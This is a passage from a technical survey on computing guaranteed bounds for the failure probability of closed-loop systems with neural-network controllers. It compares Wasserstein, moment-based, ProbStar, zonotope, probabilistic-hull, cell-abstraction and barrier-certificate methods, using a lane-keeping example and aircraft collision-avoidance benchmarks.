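Suppose, for example, that an approximate distribution places 1% of its probability at a distance of 0.2 from an obstacle, 9% at 0.5 and 90% at 1, and that the 1-Wasserstein radius is 0.02. Moving the nearest 1% to the obstacle uses 0.002 of the radius. The remaining 0.018 is enough to move another 3.6% from a distance of 0.5. The worst-case collision probability is therefore 4.6%, although the approximation gives a probability of zero.

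In the running example at step 10, the coupling formula gives its lowest bound, 0.018, at a margin of about 0.36. The exact worst case is about 0.013, which is less than a third lower and still more than 800 times the true probability. For the pendulum, the exact worst case might not improve on the formula's bound at all. If all the probability in the approximate distribution were exactly 1 away from the unsafe set, the budget would be enough to move 12.6% of it into that set, which matches the formula's bound.

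The main problem is therefore getting a small enough radius. In the running example, a radius of about 0.004 is enough to certify a failure probability below 0.001 at step 10, and about 100 well-placed quantization points achieve it. Getting within a factor of two of the true probability requires a radius of about 0.00006 and more than 6,000 points. This is practical with one state variable, but for the pendulum, adding points and mixture components shrinks the radius far too slowly to reach that accuracy.

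### From single steps to whole trajectories

Neither the one-step probabilities nor the complete state distributions determine the failure probability. A second fleet of vehicles could have the same ten state distributions as the running example, but with each vehicle staying the same number of standard deviations from the centre for the whole trip. Any vehicle outside the lane at an earlier step would then still be outside at step 10, so the failure probability would be 1.5 in 100,000. In the original system, different runs leave the lane at different times, and the failure probability is about eight times as high. The two systems differ in how the state at one step depends on the state at the step before, which the separate distributions don't include.

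The failure probability is still at least the largest of the one-step probabilities and at most their sum. The upper limit, called the union bound, holds because every run that fails is counted in the sum at least once.

| Step | Standard deviation | Probability of being outside, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 1.48 |
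| 6 to 10 | 0.231 | 1.49 each |

The ten probabilities add up to about 12.5 in 100,000, which is an upper bound on the failure probability. The sum is only about 1% higher than the failure probability because few vehicles are outside at more than one step.

These probabilities come from the linear formula. A run leaves the lane at some point under the formula if and only if it does under the network, so their sum also bounds the network's failure probability. The network's one-step probabilities are very slightly higher, because a vehicle that has left the lane returns more slowly under the clipped controller.

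The union bound is much looser when failures last for several steps. A vehicle that leaves its lane at step 3 and never returns counts eight times in a ten-step sum. The bound also grows with the horizon. In the running example, it passes 1 after about 67,000 steps, when the true failure probability is still below two thirds.

Approximation errors also add up across steps. If the pendulum's radius were 0.355 at all 20 steps, limiting the total added to the failure probability to 0.001 would allow 0.00005 per step, which would require a margin of about 50.

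Many planning methods avoid this problem by giving a weaker guarantee. Gracia and colleagues require the robot to be clear of obstacles with at least a chosen probability at each step, not over the whole path. If that probability is 99% and the path has 50 steps, their requirement alone guarantees only that the chance of a collision along the path is at most 50%. The confidence level in their result does cover the whole path, but it is the confidence that the ambiguity sets learned from data contain the true distributions, and it doesn't account for how collisions at different steps combine.

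### Removing probability once it becomes unsafe

One can avoid counting the same failure repeatedly by deleting all unsafe probability after each step and propagating only the rest. Each failing run then counts once, so the total probability deleted by the end is exactly the failure probability. Equivalently, one can treat unsafe states as absorbing, so a run that enters one never leaves.

This works well with total variation, because deleting the same states from two distributions can't increase the distance between them. The mixture method only has to drop the cells outside the lane. In the running example with narrow cells, each of the nine approximate steps adds about 0.01 to the error. The union bound sums the accumulated errors over all the steps, which gives 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.09 = 0.45. With deletion, only the final 0.09 counts. This is five times smaller, but still far too large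 to certify a failure probability near 1 in 10,000.

Wasserstein methods are harder to apply. Suppose that a vehicle that leaves its lane stays parked at the edge it crossed. The noiseless loop then moves a vehicle at 0.999 to about 0.5 and one at 1.001 to 1. Two vehicles on opposite sides of the edge end up about 0.5 apart however close together they start, so the loop has no finite Lipschitz constant. Noise must also stop acting on parked vehicles, which rules out the additive-noise method of Adams and colleagues but not the more general method of Figueiredo and colleagues.

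The β term can absorb the jump, but this makes the radius large. Because the condition on α and β covers every state, β must be large enough for the jump at the edge of the lane, even at a quantization point in the middle. With α = 1 and the vehicle settled in its lane, the average β is at least 0.14, which makes the radius at least 0.38 after one more step. A larger α would allow a smaller β, but the existing radius would then grow at every step.

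One way to avoid this problem is to define the ambiguity set over disturbance distributions instead of state distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) treats all the disturbances up to the horizon as one long random vector. Each vector determines a trajectory and its safety margin. If L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin and β is the radius of the ambiguity set (not the β above), the worst-case failure probability is at most the probability, under the assumed distribution, that the margin is no greater than Lβ. This bound requires β to limit the distance between *every* disturbance vector and its assumed counterpart. If β limits only the average distance, the bound needs an additional term from Markov's inequality.

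In the running example, the offset at any step is the latest disturbance plus half the one before, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The constant L is therefore at most √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1.155. If the true disturbance vector is never more than 0.05 from the assumed one, moving the edge of the lane inwards by 0.058 covers the difference, and the bound on the failure probability rises from about 1.2 to 3.8 in 10,000. The uncertainty is counted once for the whole trajectory, so it doesn't accumulate from step to step. But this adjustment covers only uncertainty about the disturbances. Someone still has to calculate the probabilities under the assumed distribution, which is easy in this example but usually not for a neural network.

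### Bounds from the mean and covariance alone

When only the mean and covariance of the state are known, Chebyshev's inequality still gives a bound. For a single variable with mean 0 and variance v, the probability that its absolute value is at least 1 is at most v. At step 10 of the running example, v is 0.053, so the bound is 5.3%, about 3,600 times the true value. Adding the bounds for all ten steps gives 52%.

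No tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. A vehicle that is at exactly 1 or −1 in 5.3% of runs and at 0 in the others has the same mean and variance as the real one, and its failure probability equals the bound. Gracia and colleagues note that ambiguity sets based on moments therefore remain conservative however much data one collects, while a Wasserstein set shrinks towards the true distribution.

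Worst-case conditional value-at-risk uses the same information but also accounts for how bad the failures are. At level ε, it is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, maximized over all distributions with the given mean and covariance. If the loss is positive exactly when the system is unsafe, a worst-case value of zero or less guarantees that the probability of being unsafe is at most ε.

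*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* applies this to one step of a closed loop whose neural network has three hidden neurons. The current state has two variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. At level ε, the analysis covers all states whose squared distance from the mean is at most 1/(2ε) and calculates an ellipsoid for the states that follow them.

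At ε = 0.1, this region has a radius of 2.24. It is meant to leave out at most 10% of the probability, but if the state is normally distributed, it leaves out only about 0.005%. At ε = 0.0001, the radius would be 71, or 141 standard deviations. The ellipsoid for the next state adds more slack, because the method replaces each ReLU with quadratic inequalities that also allow outputs the ReLU can't produce.

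The paper proves that, for ellipsoids of this fixed shape, the region is the same as the one from an earlier method based on Chebyshev's inequality. Controlling the severity of failures therefore makes the region neither larger nor smaller here. Some samples from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution fell outside the ellipsoids, which the guarantee allows.

A second experiment, with a classifier of handwritten digits, shows that the mean and covariance don't determine how often a network fails. The experiment used images of the digit 6 drawn from several distributions that were meant to share the same mean and covariance. The network classified all the normally distributed images correctly, but only 94.3% of those from the t-distribution. For the t-distribution, the average margin over the worst 20% of images was slightly negative, at −0.09. According to the paper, the safety condition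 at that level should have held for every distribution with this mean and covariance, so the result is at odds with the intended guarantee.

Higher moments make the bounds much tighter. In the running example at step 10, the fourth moment of the offset gives a bound of 0.0085 and the eighth gives 0.00085. The eighteenth moment gives the tightest bound, 0.00012, which is eight times the true probability. Such a high moment is hard to know, because it depends almost entirely on extremely rare outcomes.

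*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) uses any finite set of moments, or ranges for them, to bound the probability of ever entering the unsafe region. The method searches for a function of state and time that is at least 1 in the unsafe region, is never negative, and never increases along a trajectory. If a trajectory ever becomes unsafe, the function must have been at least 1 at the start. By Markov's inequality, the failure probability is then at most the function's average over the starting states. The method keeps the function's starting values below a polynomial, and the known moments determine that polynomial's average.

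Loureiro and Cunis state their problem in terms of the single worst moment, but this argument also covers runs that fail at different times, so it needs no union bound. It assumes that only the starting state is random. The computation also requires the dynamics to be polynomials or ratios of polynomials, which rules out ReLU controllers.

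## Can the probability of failure be bounded by tracking regions with their probability mass?

A bound on the distance between a distribution and its approximation is loose because it has to allow for every way the approximation could be wrong. Other methods keep the original distribution. They divide the possible inputs into regions, calculate the probability of each region (its mass), and use worst-case analysis to find where the states in each region can go.

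Three regions are enough to show the idea. Suppose again that x is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and that we want the probability that the noiseless update g(x) exceeds 0.6.

| Region of x | Mass | Range of g(x) | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | Never |
| 1 to 1.2 | 0.341 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Possibly |
| Above 1.2 | 0.159 | Above 0.7 | Always |

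The probability of exceeding 0.6 is therefore at least 0.159 and at most 0.159 + 0.341 = 0.500. The true value is 0.309. Splitting the middle region at 1.05 would lower the upper bound to 0.401, because states between 1 and 1.05 always end up below 0.6. Splitting it at 1.1 instead would make both bounds equal the true value.

### ProbStars

A ProbStar, short for probabilistic star, represents a region of states together with the random variables that generate them. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines it by a centre c, a generator matrix V, a vector α of normally distributed variables, and linear constraints Cα ≤ d. The ProbStar contains every state x = c + Vα for which α satisfies the constraints. Its probability mass is the probability that α satisfies them.

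A linear layer with matrix A and vector b changes the centre to Ac + b and the generator matrix to AV. The constraints and probability mass stay the same. *NNV* (2020) describes a verification tool that uses stars without probabilities. According to the paper, stars are preferable to ordinary polyhedra because they make linear maps and cuts along a flat boundary easier to compute.

The cuts come from the ReLUs. If a unit's input is positive throughout the region, the unit changes nothing. If the input is negative throughout, the unit's row in c and V becomes zero. If it can be either, the method cuts the region in two. One piece gets the constraint that the input is at least 0, and the other gets the opposite constraint and has the unit's row set to zero. The network is linear on each piece, so this step introduces no error.

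In the running example, the state after the first step equals the disturbance w(0), so c = 0, V = 1 and there are no constraints. The controller's two ReLUs then cut this region at −1 and 1.

| Piece | State after the second step | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| w(0) below −1 | w(0) + 0.5 + w(1) | 0.0000003 |
| w(0) from −1 to 1 | 0.5w(0) + w(1) | 0.9999994 |
| w(0) above 1 | w(0) − 0.5 + w(1) | 0.0000003 |

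Finding the failure probability requires following only the middle piece, because runs in the other two have already failed. After ten steps, this piece has 20 constraints on the ten disturbances, two per step, which keep x(t) between −1 and 1. Its mass is the safety probability, about 0.99988, so the failure probability is about 0.00012. The calculation needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a union bound, because the same disturbances determine the state at every step.

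The example is simple because the controller's bends are at the edges of the lane. If the controller steered harder on the left of the centre than on the right, it would also have a bend at 0, which would cut every safe piece in two at each step after the first. There would be 512 safe pieces after ten steps and more than 500 trillion after 50.

### What discarding light pieces does to the bound

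The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. These 300 units could in principle cut the input region into 2³⁰⁰ pieces, but most combinations of active and inactive units never occur. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that can follow all the remaining pieces or discard those whose probability mass falls below a threshold. With 16 cores, the tool answered 90 queries about these networks in roughly 24 hours, taking between 5 seconds and 2 hours for each.

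One query concerned network 1-6 and property 2, a requirement the network violates if it scores "clear of conflict" higher than each of the four turn commands.

| Discard pieces lighter than | Pieces at the output | Pieces with a violation | Violation probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 376,352 | 80,621 | 0.000009 | 1,287 |
| 0.00001 | 4,874 | 2,662 | 0.000004 to 0.054 | 228 |

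Discarding pieces made the calculation almost six times faster but raised the upper bound on the probability of failure from 0.000009 to 0.054. The tool doesn't compute where a discarded piece would have ended up, so it has to count all of that piece's mass as possibly unsafe. Each piece had very little mass, but the tool discarded more than 5,000 of them. To certify a probability below 0.0001, the total discarded mass has to stay below that limit, so the threshold for discarding a single piece must be much lower.

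Both rows cover only inputs within three standard deviations of their means. About 1.3% of a normal distribution with five independent variables lies outside that box. If those inputs count as possibly unsafe too, the upper bound is 0.013 even when the tool keeps every piece.

Tran and colleagues also drew 10 million random inputs in 223 seconds, and four violated the property. The upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore about one in a million. The ProbStar calculation with discarding took almost the same time and gave an upper bound about 50,000 times higher, but its bound is meant to hold with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

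### The masses are themselves estimates

The sampling result also contradicts the supposedly exact probability. If the violation probability were 0.000009, 10 million samples would contain about 91 violations, but they contained only four. The 1.3% outside the box is far too little to explain the difference. Tran and colleagues don't comment on this discrepancy.

The tool follows the pieces exactly, so the likely source of error is the last step, calculating the mass of each piece. This requires integrating a normal density over a region with many flat sides, which generally has no closed-form solution. The work on ProbStars cites methods by Genz and by Botev that estimate such integrals from random or quasi-random points, so the calculated masses are approximate.

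In *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, Goubault and Putot (2024) list the results that the developers of ProbStars published in 2023, which gave a violation probability of 0.0000187 for this query, about twice the later value. Goubault and Putot also reran the calculation and got 0.0000156 with eight processor cores, 0.0000068 with four and 0.0000072 with one, although an exact calculation wouldn't depend on the number of cores.

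Another query shows that the tool's bounds can be wrong too. For network 1-7 and property 3, Goubault and Putot proved that every input in the box leads to a violation, so the violation probability is the mass of the whole box, 0.9866. StarV gives this value when it keeps all pieces. With discarding, it gives a range from 0.9850 to 0.9853, which doesn't contain the true value. The error is small, but it makes the bounds unsound. A sound bound would require a guaranteed limit on the error of every integral.

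### ProbStars in a closed loop

StarV can also analyse a closed loop over many steps, provided that the vehicle's dynamics are linear. It takes requirements written in ProbStar temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "always safe from step 0 to step 5" or "unsafe at some point before step 20". An "always" condition requires α to satisfy the constraints for every step at once, while "at some point" requires it to satisfy those for at least one step, so the values of α that qualify form a union of regions that may overlap.

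Adding the regions' masses would count their overlaps more than once. Tran's slides therefore use the inclusion-exclusion formula, which subtracts the mass of each overlap between two regions, adds back the mass of each overlap among three, and so on. With 20 overlapping regions, the full formula has over a million terms. StarV also has a version that needs less computation and estimates only a lower and an upper bound.

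The closed-loop tests use adaptive cruise control, in which a network keeps a car a safe distance from the car ahead. Tran's slides give the probability that the distance becomes too short within T steps and stays too short for the next five.

| T | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000000337 | 0.00000000341 |
| 20 | 0.01902 | 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 | 0.0125 |

These intervals are very narrow, but they can't all be right if the three rows describe the same system. Any run that meets the condition within 20 steps also meets it within 30, so the probability can't decrease between the last two rows.

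The StarV paper reports a cruise-control test of up to 50 steps, with a network whose label suggests five layers of 20 units. StarV took 29 seconds for 50 steps, while the comparison method took 357 seconds to calculate how far the system stays from violating the requirement. StarV's lower and upper bounds on the probability of meeting the requirement were both 0.9512 at every horizon. This is the probability that four independent normal variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means. The comparison method found a positive margin throughout, so the requirement probably holds for every starting state in the box, and 0.9512 is just the probability mass of that box. If so, the test shows that StarV is fast, but not that it can calculate a small failure probability.

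Tran and colleagues also report results for nine linear systems with up to 10,000 state variables and no neural network. These systems have no ReLUs to split the regions, so the number of state variables matters much less than the number of ReLU bends. Noise makes the final integral harder to compute, because new disturbances at every step add variables to α.

### Boxes and zonotopes

A region's probability mass doesn't have to be estimated if the region is a box and the inputs are independent. The mass is then the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its side of the box, which a standard formula gives for normal distributions.

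A list of intervals with their masses is called an interval Dempster-Shafer structure. The three-region table without its last column is an example. The total mass of the intervals that lie entirely in the unsafe set is the lower bound on the probability of being unsafe, and the total mass of all the intervals that touch the set is the upper bound.

Tracking each unit of a network with separate intervals loses the dependence between units that share inputs. Goubault and Putot show this with a network that has two uniformly distributed inputs and two ReLUs. The probability that its second output is at least 2 is exactly 0.25. With 1,000 intervals per input, the plain interval method bounds this probability between 0.062 and 0.502, and using more intervals hardly narrows this range.

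They solve this by sending each combination of input intervals through the network as a zonotope, a region of the form c + Γε in which every component of ε ranges from −1 to 1. Linear layers transform zonotopes exactly and preserve the relationships between units. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the method replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one instead of splitting it, so the number of regions never grows. For the small network, the resulting bounds are 0.25 and 0.251.

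The amount of computation depends on the initial number of combinations of input intervals. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, Goubault and Putot used between 5 and 80 intervals for each of the five inputs, which gives 600,000 zonotopes.

### Probabilistic hulls

An even division wastes effort on regions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to put the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Their "probabilistic hulls" are boxes aligned with the normal distribution of the inputs, so the mass formula also covers correlated inputs. The algorithm repeats these steps:

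1. Take the undecided box with the most mass.
2. Run the network on random inputs from this box, and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit.
3. Fit a regression tree to these samples. Each branching of the tree is a cut through the box.
4. Check each new box with CROWN, a tool that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, and classify it as safe, unsafe or undecided.

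The samples only determine where to cut the boxes. A bad sample can make the result less precise but not wrong, because CROWN checks every box before its probability mass counts as safe or unsafe.

The table compares the three methods on property 2. It gives the range for the violation probability, with the time in seconds.

| Network | ProbStars with discarding | Zonotopes | Hulls |
|---|---|---|---|
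| 1-6 | 0.000003 to 0.053 (207) | 0 to 0.020 (46) | 0 to 0.015 (47) |
| 2-9 | 0.0003 to 0.107 (505) | 0 to 0.077 (51) | 0.0001 to 0.046 (249) |
| 3-1 | 0.031 to 0.073 (203) | 0.017 to 0.088 (44) | 0.028 to 0.077 (190) |
| 3-7 | 0.002 to 0.075 (331) | 0.0001 to 0.136 (44) | 0.0001 to 0.076 (386) |
| 5-3 | about 0 to 0.033 (140) | 0 to 0.039 (40) | 0 to 0.027 (81) |

The times come from different computers, and the hull method used a graphics processor. The hull ranges seem to include the 1.3% of mass outside the three-standard-deviation box, which the other two columns leave out. None of Li and colleagues' lower bounds on safety exceeds 0.9866, the mass of that box. If this is right, the hull method left only about 0.002 undecided inside the box for network 1-6. But Li and colleagues tuned their settings on that network, and the other results are less impressive.

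Li and colleagues used a basic version of the method from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) as a second comparison. Their version always halves the longest side of a box, and it did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. It did better on copies of these networks with a smooth activation function, which ProbStars can't handle, but left up to 23% of the probability mass undecided after half an hour, while the hull method left at most 8%.

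More inputs make the problem much harder. Li and colleagues also tested a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, discarding regions with a mass below 0.001. Their method left 8% to 65% of the mass undecided, while ProbStars with the same threshold left 36% to 83%. Goubault and Putot obtained upper bounds of 0.0005 to 0.034 on this benchmark in under 90 seconds, using about 1.8 million zonotopes. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the hull method isn't always the best choice.

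All these upper bounds are high by the standards of safety certification. Testing 195 random inputs without finding a violation would support the best bound in the table, 0.015, at 95% confidence.

The hull and zonotope experiments also cover only a single pass through a network, so a violation of property 2 means bad advice at one moment rather than a collision. One could treat ten steps of the running example as one large network and divide its inputs, the ten disturbances, into boxes, but the number of inputs would grow with the horizon, and nine are already difficult for hulls. Finite-state abstractions avoid this growth by reusing the same regions at every step.

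### When the distribution is only partly known

So far, the mass of each region was a single number, which requires a known input distribution. When the distribution of a variable x is only partly known, a probability box, or p-box, bounds it with two curves. For every value v, the true probability that x is at most v lies between them. For example, if the mean of a normal variable is only known to be between 0 and 1, the p-box contains all the normal distributions with a mean in that range, along with many other distributions.

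An *interval belief structure* is a list of intervals in which the probability mass of each interval is also given as a range. Suppose the mean in the three-region example is only known to be between 0.95 and 1.05.

| Region of x | Mass with mean 1 | Mass with uncertain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.500 | 0.401 to 0.599 |
| 1 to 1.2 | 0.341 | 0.296 to 0.372 |
| Above 1.2 | 0.159 | 0.106 to 0.227 |

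The probability that g(x) exceeds 0.6 is now between 0.106 and 0.599, instead of between 0.159 and 0.500. The range is wider because it no longer relies on an exact mean.

With several variables, the dependence between them can matter more than their individual distributions. Suppose a vehicle crashes exactly when a strong gust and a large sensor error happen together, and each has a probability of 1%. If they are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01%. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability of a crash could be anything from 0 to 1%.

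A copula is a function that describes the dependence separately from the individual distributions. C(u, v) is the probability that the first variable is in its lowest share u and the second is in its lowest share v. For the crash, both variables have to be in their highest 1%, which has the probability

1 − C(0.99, 1) − C(1, 0.99) + C(0.99, 0.99) = C(0.99, 0.99) − 0.98.

Independence gives C(0.99, 0.99) = 0.9801. If the dependence is unknown, the value can be anywhere from 0.98 to 0.99, which gives the range above.

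In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda combine Dempster-Shafer structures with a known copula and update both at every layer. For the small network with two inputs, this narrows the range from 0.062–0.502 to 0.248–0.252, almost as good as zonotopes, in about twice the time. The method also works with smooth activation functions and with requirements that involve several outputs. Goubault and colleagues applied it to networks with one to eight layers that imitate the braking decisions of the European Train Control System. They warn that the loss from using intervals gets worse with depth. Their calculations cover a single pass through the network, and their slides mention the closed loop only as motivation.

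*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, June 2026) extended this to copulas that are also uncertain. An imprecise copula consists of a lower and an upper limit for C. To find the smallest possible mass of a combination of intervals, the method uses the lower limit for the terms with a plus sign and the upper limit for those with a minus sign. To find the largest possible mass, it swaps the two limits.

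At a linear layer, every combination of input intervals produces an interval for each output. The method records which combination produced each interval so that it can calculate the limits of the copula for the next layer. The jump that a ReLU creates at 0 causes difficulty here too, so the method merges all intervals that reach 0 or below into one, which is safe but loses detail. The final lower and upper bounds hold for every distribution and every dependence consistent with the inputs.

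Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove these properties but haven't yet implemented the method. They point out that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of units per layer, and that the number of intervals grows exponentially from layer to layer. With 10 intervals for each of 50 units, a single unit in the next layer would have 10⁵⁰ intervals, so the method would have to merge most of them. Merging keeps the bounds valid but makes them wider. Goubault and Putot's zonotope method already has this problem in a milder form. They describe it as too conservative in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) and turn to sampling instead.

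## Can the probability of failure be bounded by working backwards from the unsafe states?

Tracking regions forwards requires a known starting distribution, and the regions split into more pieces at every step. Working backwards from the unsafe states avoids both problems. Let V(k, x) be the probability that a run from state x is unsafe at least once within k steps. For an unsafe x, V(k, x) is 1. For a safe x, V(0, x) is 0 and

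V(k+1, x) = average of V(k, x′),

where x′ is the next state and the average covers all possible disturbances. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, prove this recursion for a general class of random systems. It counts each failing run once, so there is no need for a union bound.

In the running example, the recursion gives these failure probabilities:

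| Starting offset | Within 1 step | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre of the lane) | 0.0000006 | 0.00012 |
| 0.5 | 0.00009 | 0.00026 |
| 1 (edge of the lane) | 0.0062 | 0.0067 |

A single calculation covers every start, including these three. Simulations from the centre give no information about a vehicle that starts at the edge, which is more than 50 times as likely to fail.

### Dividing the state space into cells

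A computer can't store V separately for every value of a continuous state, so a finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and uses one upper bound for each. At every step, the recursion calculates the bound as if the state were at the most dangerous point of its cell. This turns the system into a Markov decision process in which an adversary moves the state within its current cell before each step. The adversary could also leave the state where it is, so the true failure probability can't exceed the calculated one.

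In the running example, the adversary always picks the end of the cell further from the centre. Ten cells, each 0.2 wide, give a failure probability of 0.00065, about five times the true value. With 200 cells, the result is less than 10% too high. The total variation method needed about 750,000 cells to get the error that low, because it counts every misplaced vehicle as a possible failure, while the backward recursion counts only the change in failure probability, which is tiny in most of the lane.

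A network makes this harder because its action varies within a cell. In the cell from 0.8 to 1, the running example's controller steers by −0.4 to −0.5. If the analysis uses only these two ranges, it must include the case of a vehicle at 1 that steers by only −0.4. The bound on the probability of failing in the next step then rises from 0.0062 to 0.023.

Often the analyst has only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. For example, the chance of leaving the lane in one step from the cell between 0.8 and 1 is between 0.0013 and 0.0062. A model with such limits is called an interval Markov decision process. Its adversary may choose any probabilities within the limits that add up to 1.

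In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use only the upper limits, for robots with linear dynamics and normal noise. Each limit may come from a different state in the cell, so the limits for one cell can add up to much more than 1. To reduce this error, Sun and colleagues merge cells that are far apart, since no single state can be likely to move to both. Their recursion bounds the probability of being in an obstacle exactly k steps later. To bound the probability of being in one at any step within the horizon, it would also have to keep the value of every unsafe cell at 1.

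### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues applied the cell method to VerticalCAS, an open-source system that advises a pilot to climb, descend or do neither. It has nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 25 units. The networks' inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A failure occurs if they are also within 100 feet vertically at that time. Each second, the model draws each aircraft's acceleration from three values. When an advisory is active, the pilot's aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

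A verification tool lists the possible advisories within each cell. The recursion assumes the most dangerous advisory and, for each possible acceleration, the most dangerous cell the aircraft could reach. Katz and colleagues reduce the error from both assumptions by splitting a cell if the network could give several advisories in it, or if the cells reachable from it have very different failure probabilities.

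In the first test, the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. The bounds cover every starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

| Cells split by | Cells | Seconds | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory only | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Advisory, and successors that differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Advisory, and successors that differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
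| Advisory, and successors that differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| The same, with further splits by advisory | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Nearly all the improvement in the bound came from using smaller cells in the part of the state space where a small difference in position determines whether the aircraft collide. Knowing the network's output almost everywhere was not enough for a useful bound.

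Analyzing the full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. In the worst starting state, both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Katz and colleagues also ran simulations from various starting states, 1,000 from each, and found a similar pattern with a slightly smaller dangerous region.

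A bound of 6% is far above what aviation allows, though part of it comes from the pessimistic assumption about pilots. If 1,000 simulations from one state produced no failure, the zero-failure rule would give a bound of 0.3% for that state at 95% confidence. The 6% bound, by contrast, holds with certainty in the model and for every starting state. Early in the project, the calculation also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

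### Why the number of cells grows so fast

Each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid cells. In the worst cell of the full model, each vertical speed spans about 0.78 feet per second, so covering the full range from −100 to 100 would take 256 such intervals. An even grid for the simplified problem would have 236 million cells, and adding the other aircraft's vertical speed at this resolution would raise that to about 60 billion.

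Splitting cells only where necessary kept the count here to 12 million, about a twentieth of the even grid, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially. Katz and colleagues expect the method to work for controllers that take a few physical quantities as input, but not for those that take images.

Another way to use fewer cells is to create only those the system can reach. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from boxes of initial states and follow them forwards up to the horizon. They cut each box into parts within which the network chooses a single action, then solve the resulting Markov decision process. They tested this on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, using networks with three layers of 64 units. The only randomness was a 20% chance of a fault that made the system carry out an action twice.

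| System | State variables | Boxes | Horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | up to 160,000, or 225,000 after refinement | 7 steps | about 50 minutes |
| Cart and pole | 4 | up to 75,000 | 7 steps | about 30 minutes |

The cart and pole needed fewer boxes despite having more variables, because the number of boxes depends on which states the system can reach. But the boxes multiply with each step, and seven steps is very short compared with the training episodes, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. A single starting state would be trivial to check, because two possible outcomes per step give at most 128 trajectories in seven steps. The difficulty comes almost entirely from covering infinitely many starting states. Bacci and Parker proved that, from some of these states, failure within seven steps is impossible.

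*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026; first presented at a workshop in 2025) groups states into cells by which conditions they satisfy, such as "x + y is at most 1", so the cells don't have to be boxes. The method begins with a single condition, whether the state is unsafe. If the resulting failure probability is too high, the algorithm looks for the most likely paths to failure and checks whether the real system could follow them from a common starting state. If so, the paths give a lower bound on the failure probability. Otherwise, the algorithm adds conditions to separate the states it had wrongly grouped together. The results hold for unlimited time, but the state variables have to be whole numbers.

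Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a planning task and a network with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units. In 16 of them, the algorithm narrowed the failure probability to a range at most 0.05 wide within 12 hours. For one network that stacks four blocks, it found a range of 0.17 to 0.19 in about two hours. In ten of the 16 completed cases, the network failed at least 95% of the time, and no upper bound in any of the 32 was below 0.19. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can analyse bad controllers, but not that it can certify good ones. General-purpose model checkers solved only one of the 32 cases.

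### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids cells by using a formula that is never lower than the true failure probability. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 if x is unsafe.
- From any safe x, the average of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c, for some fixed c ≥ 0.

The probability of failure within T steps from x(0) is then at most B(x(0)) + cT.

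To prove this, we show by induction that V(k, x) ≤ B(x) + ck for every state x. For k = 0, this is the first two conditions. Suppose it holds for k. If x is unsafe, V(k+1, x) is 1 and B(x) is at least 1, so the bound holds for k+1. If x is safe, V(k+1, x) is the average of V(k, x′), which is at most the average of B(x′) plus ck. By the third condition, this is at most B(x) + c + ck, which is the bound for k+1.

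In the running example, we can try B(x) = x². Its average at the next step is 0.25x² + 0.04, so B rises on average by at most 0.04, at x = 0. Since B(0) = 0, the bound over ten steps is 0.4. This bound is valid but poor, because the certificate adds the largest possible average rise at every step, and for x² that rise occurs in the centre of the lane, where the vehicle is safest.

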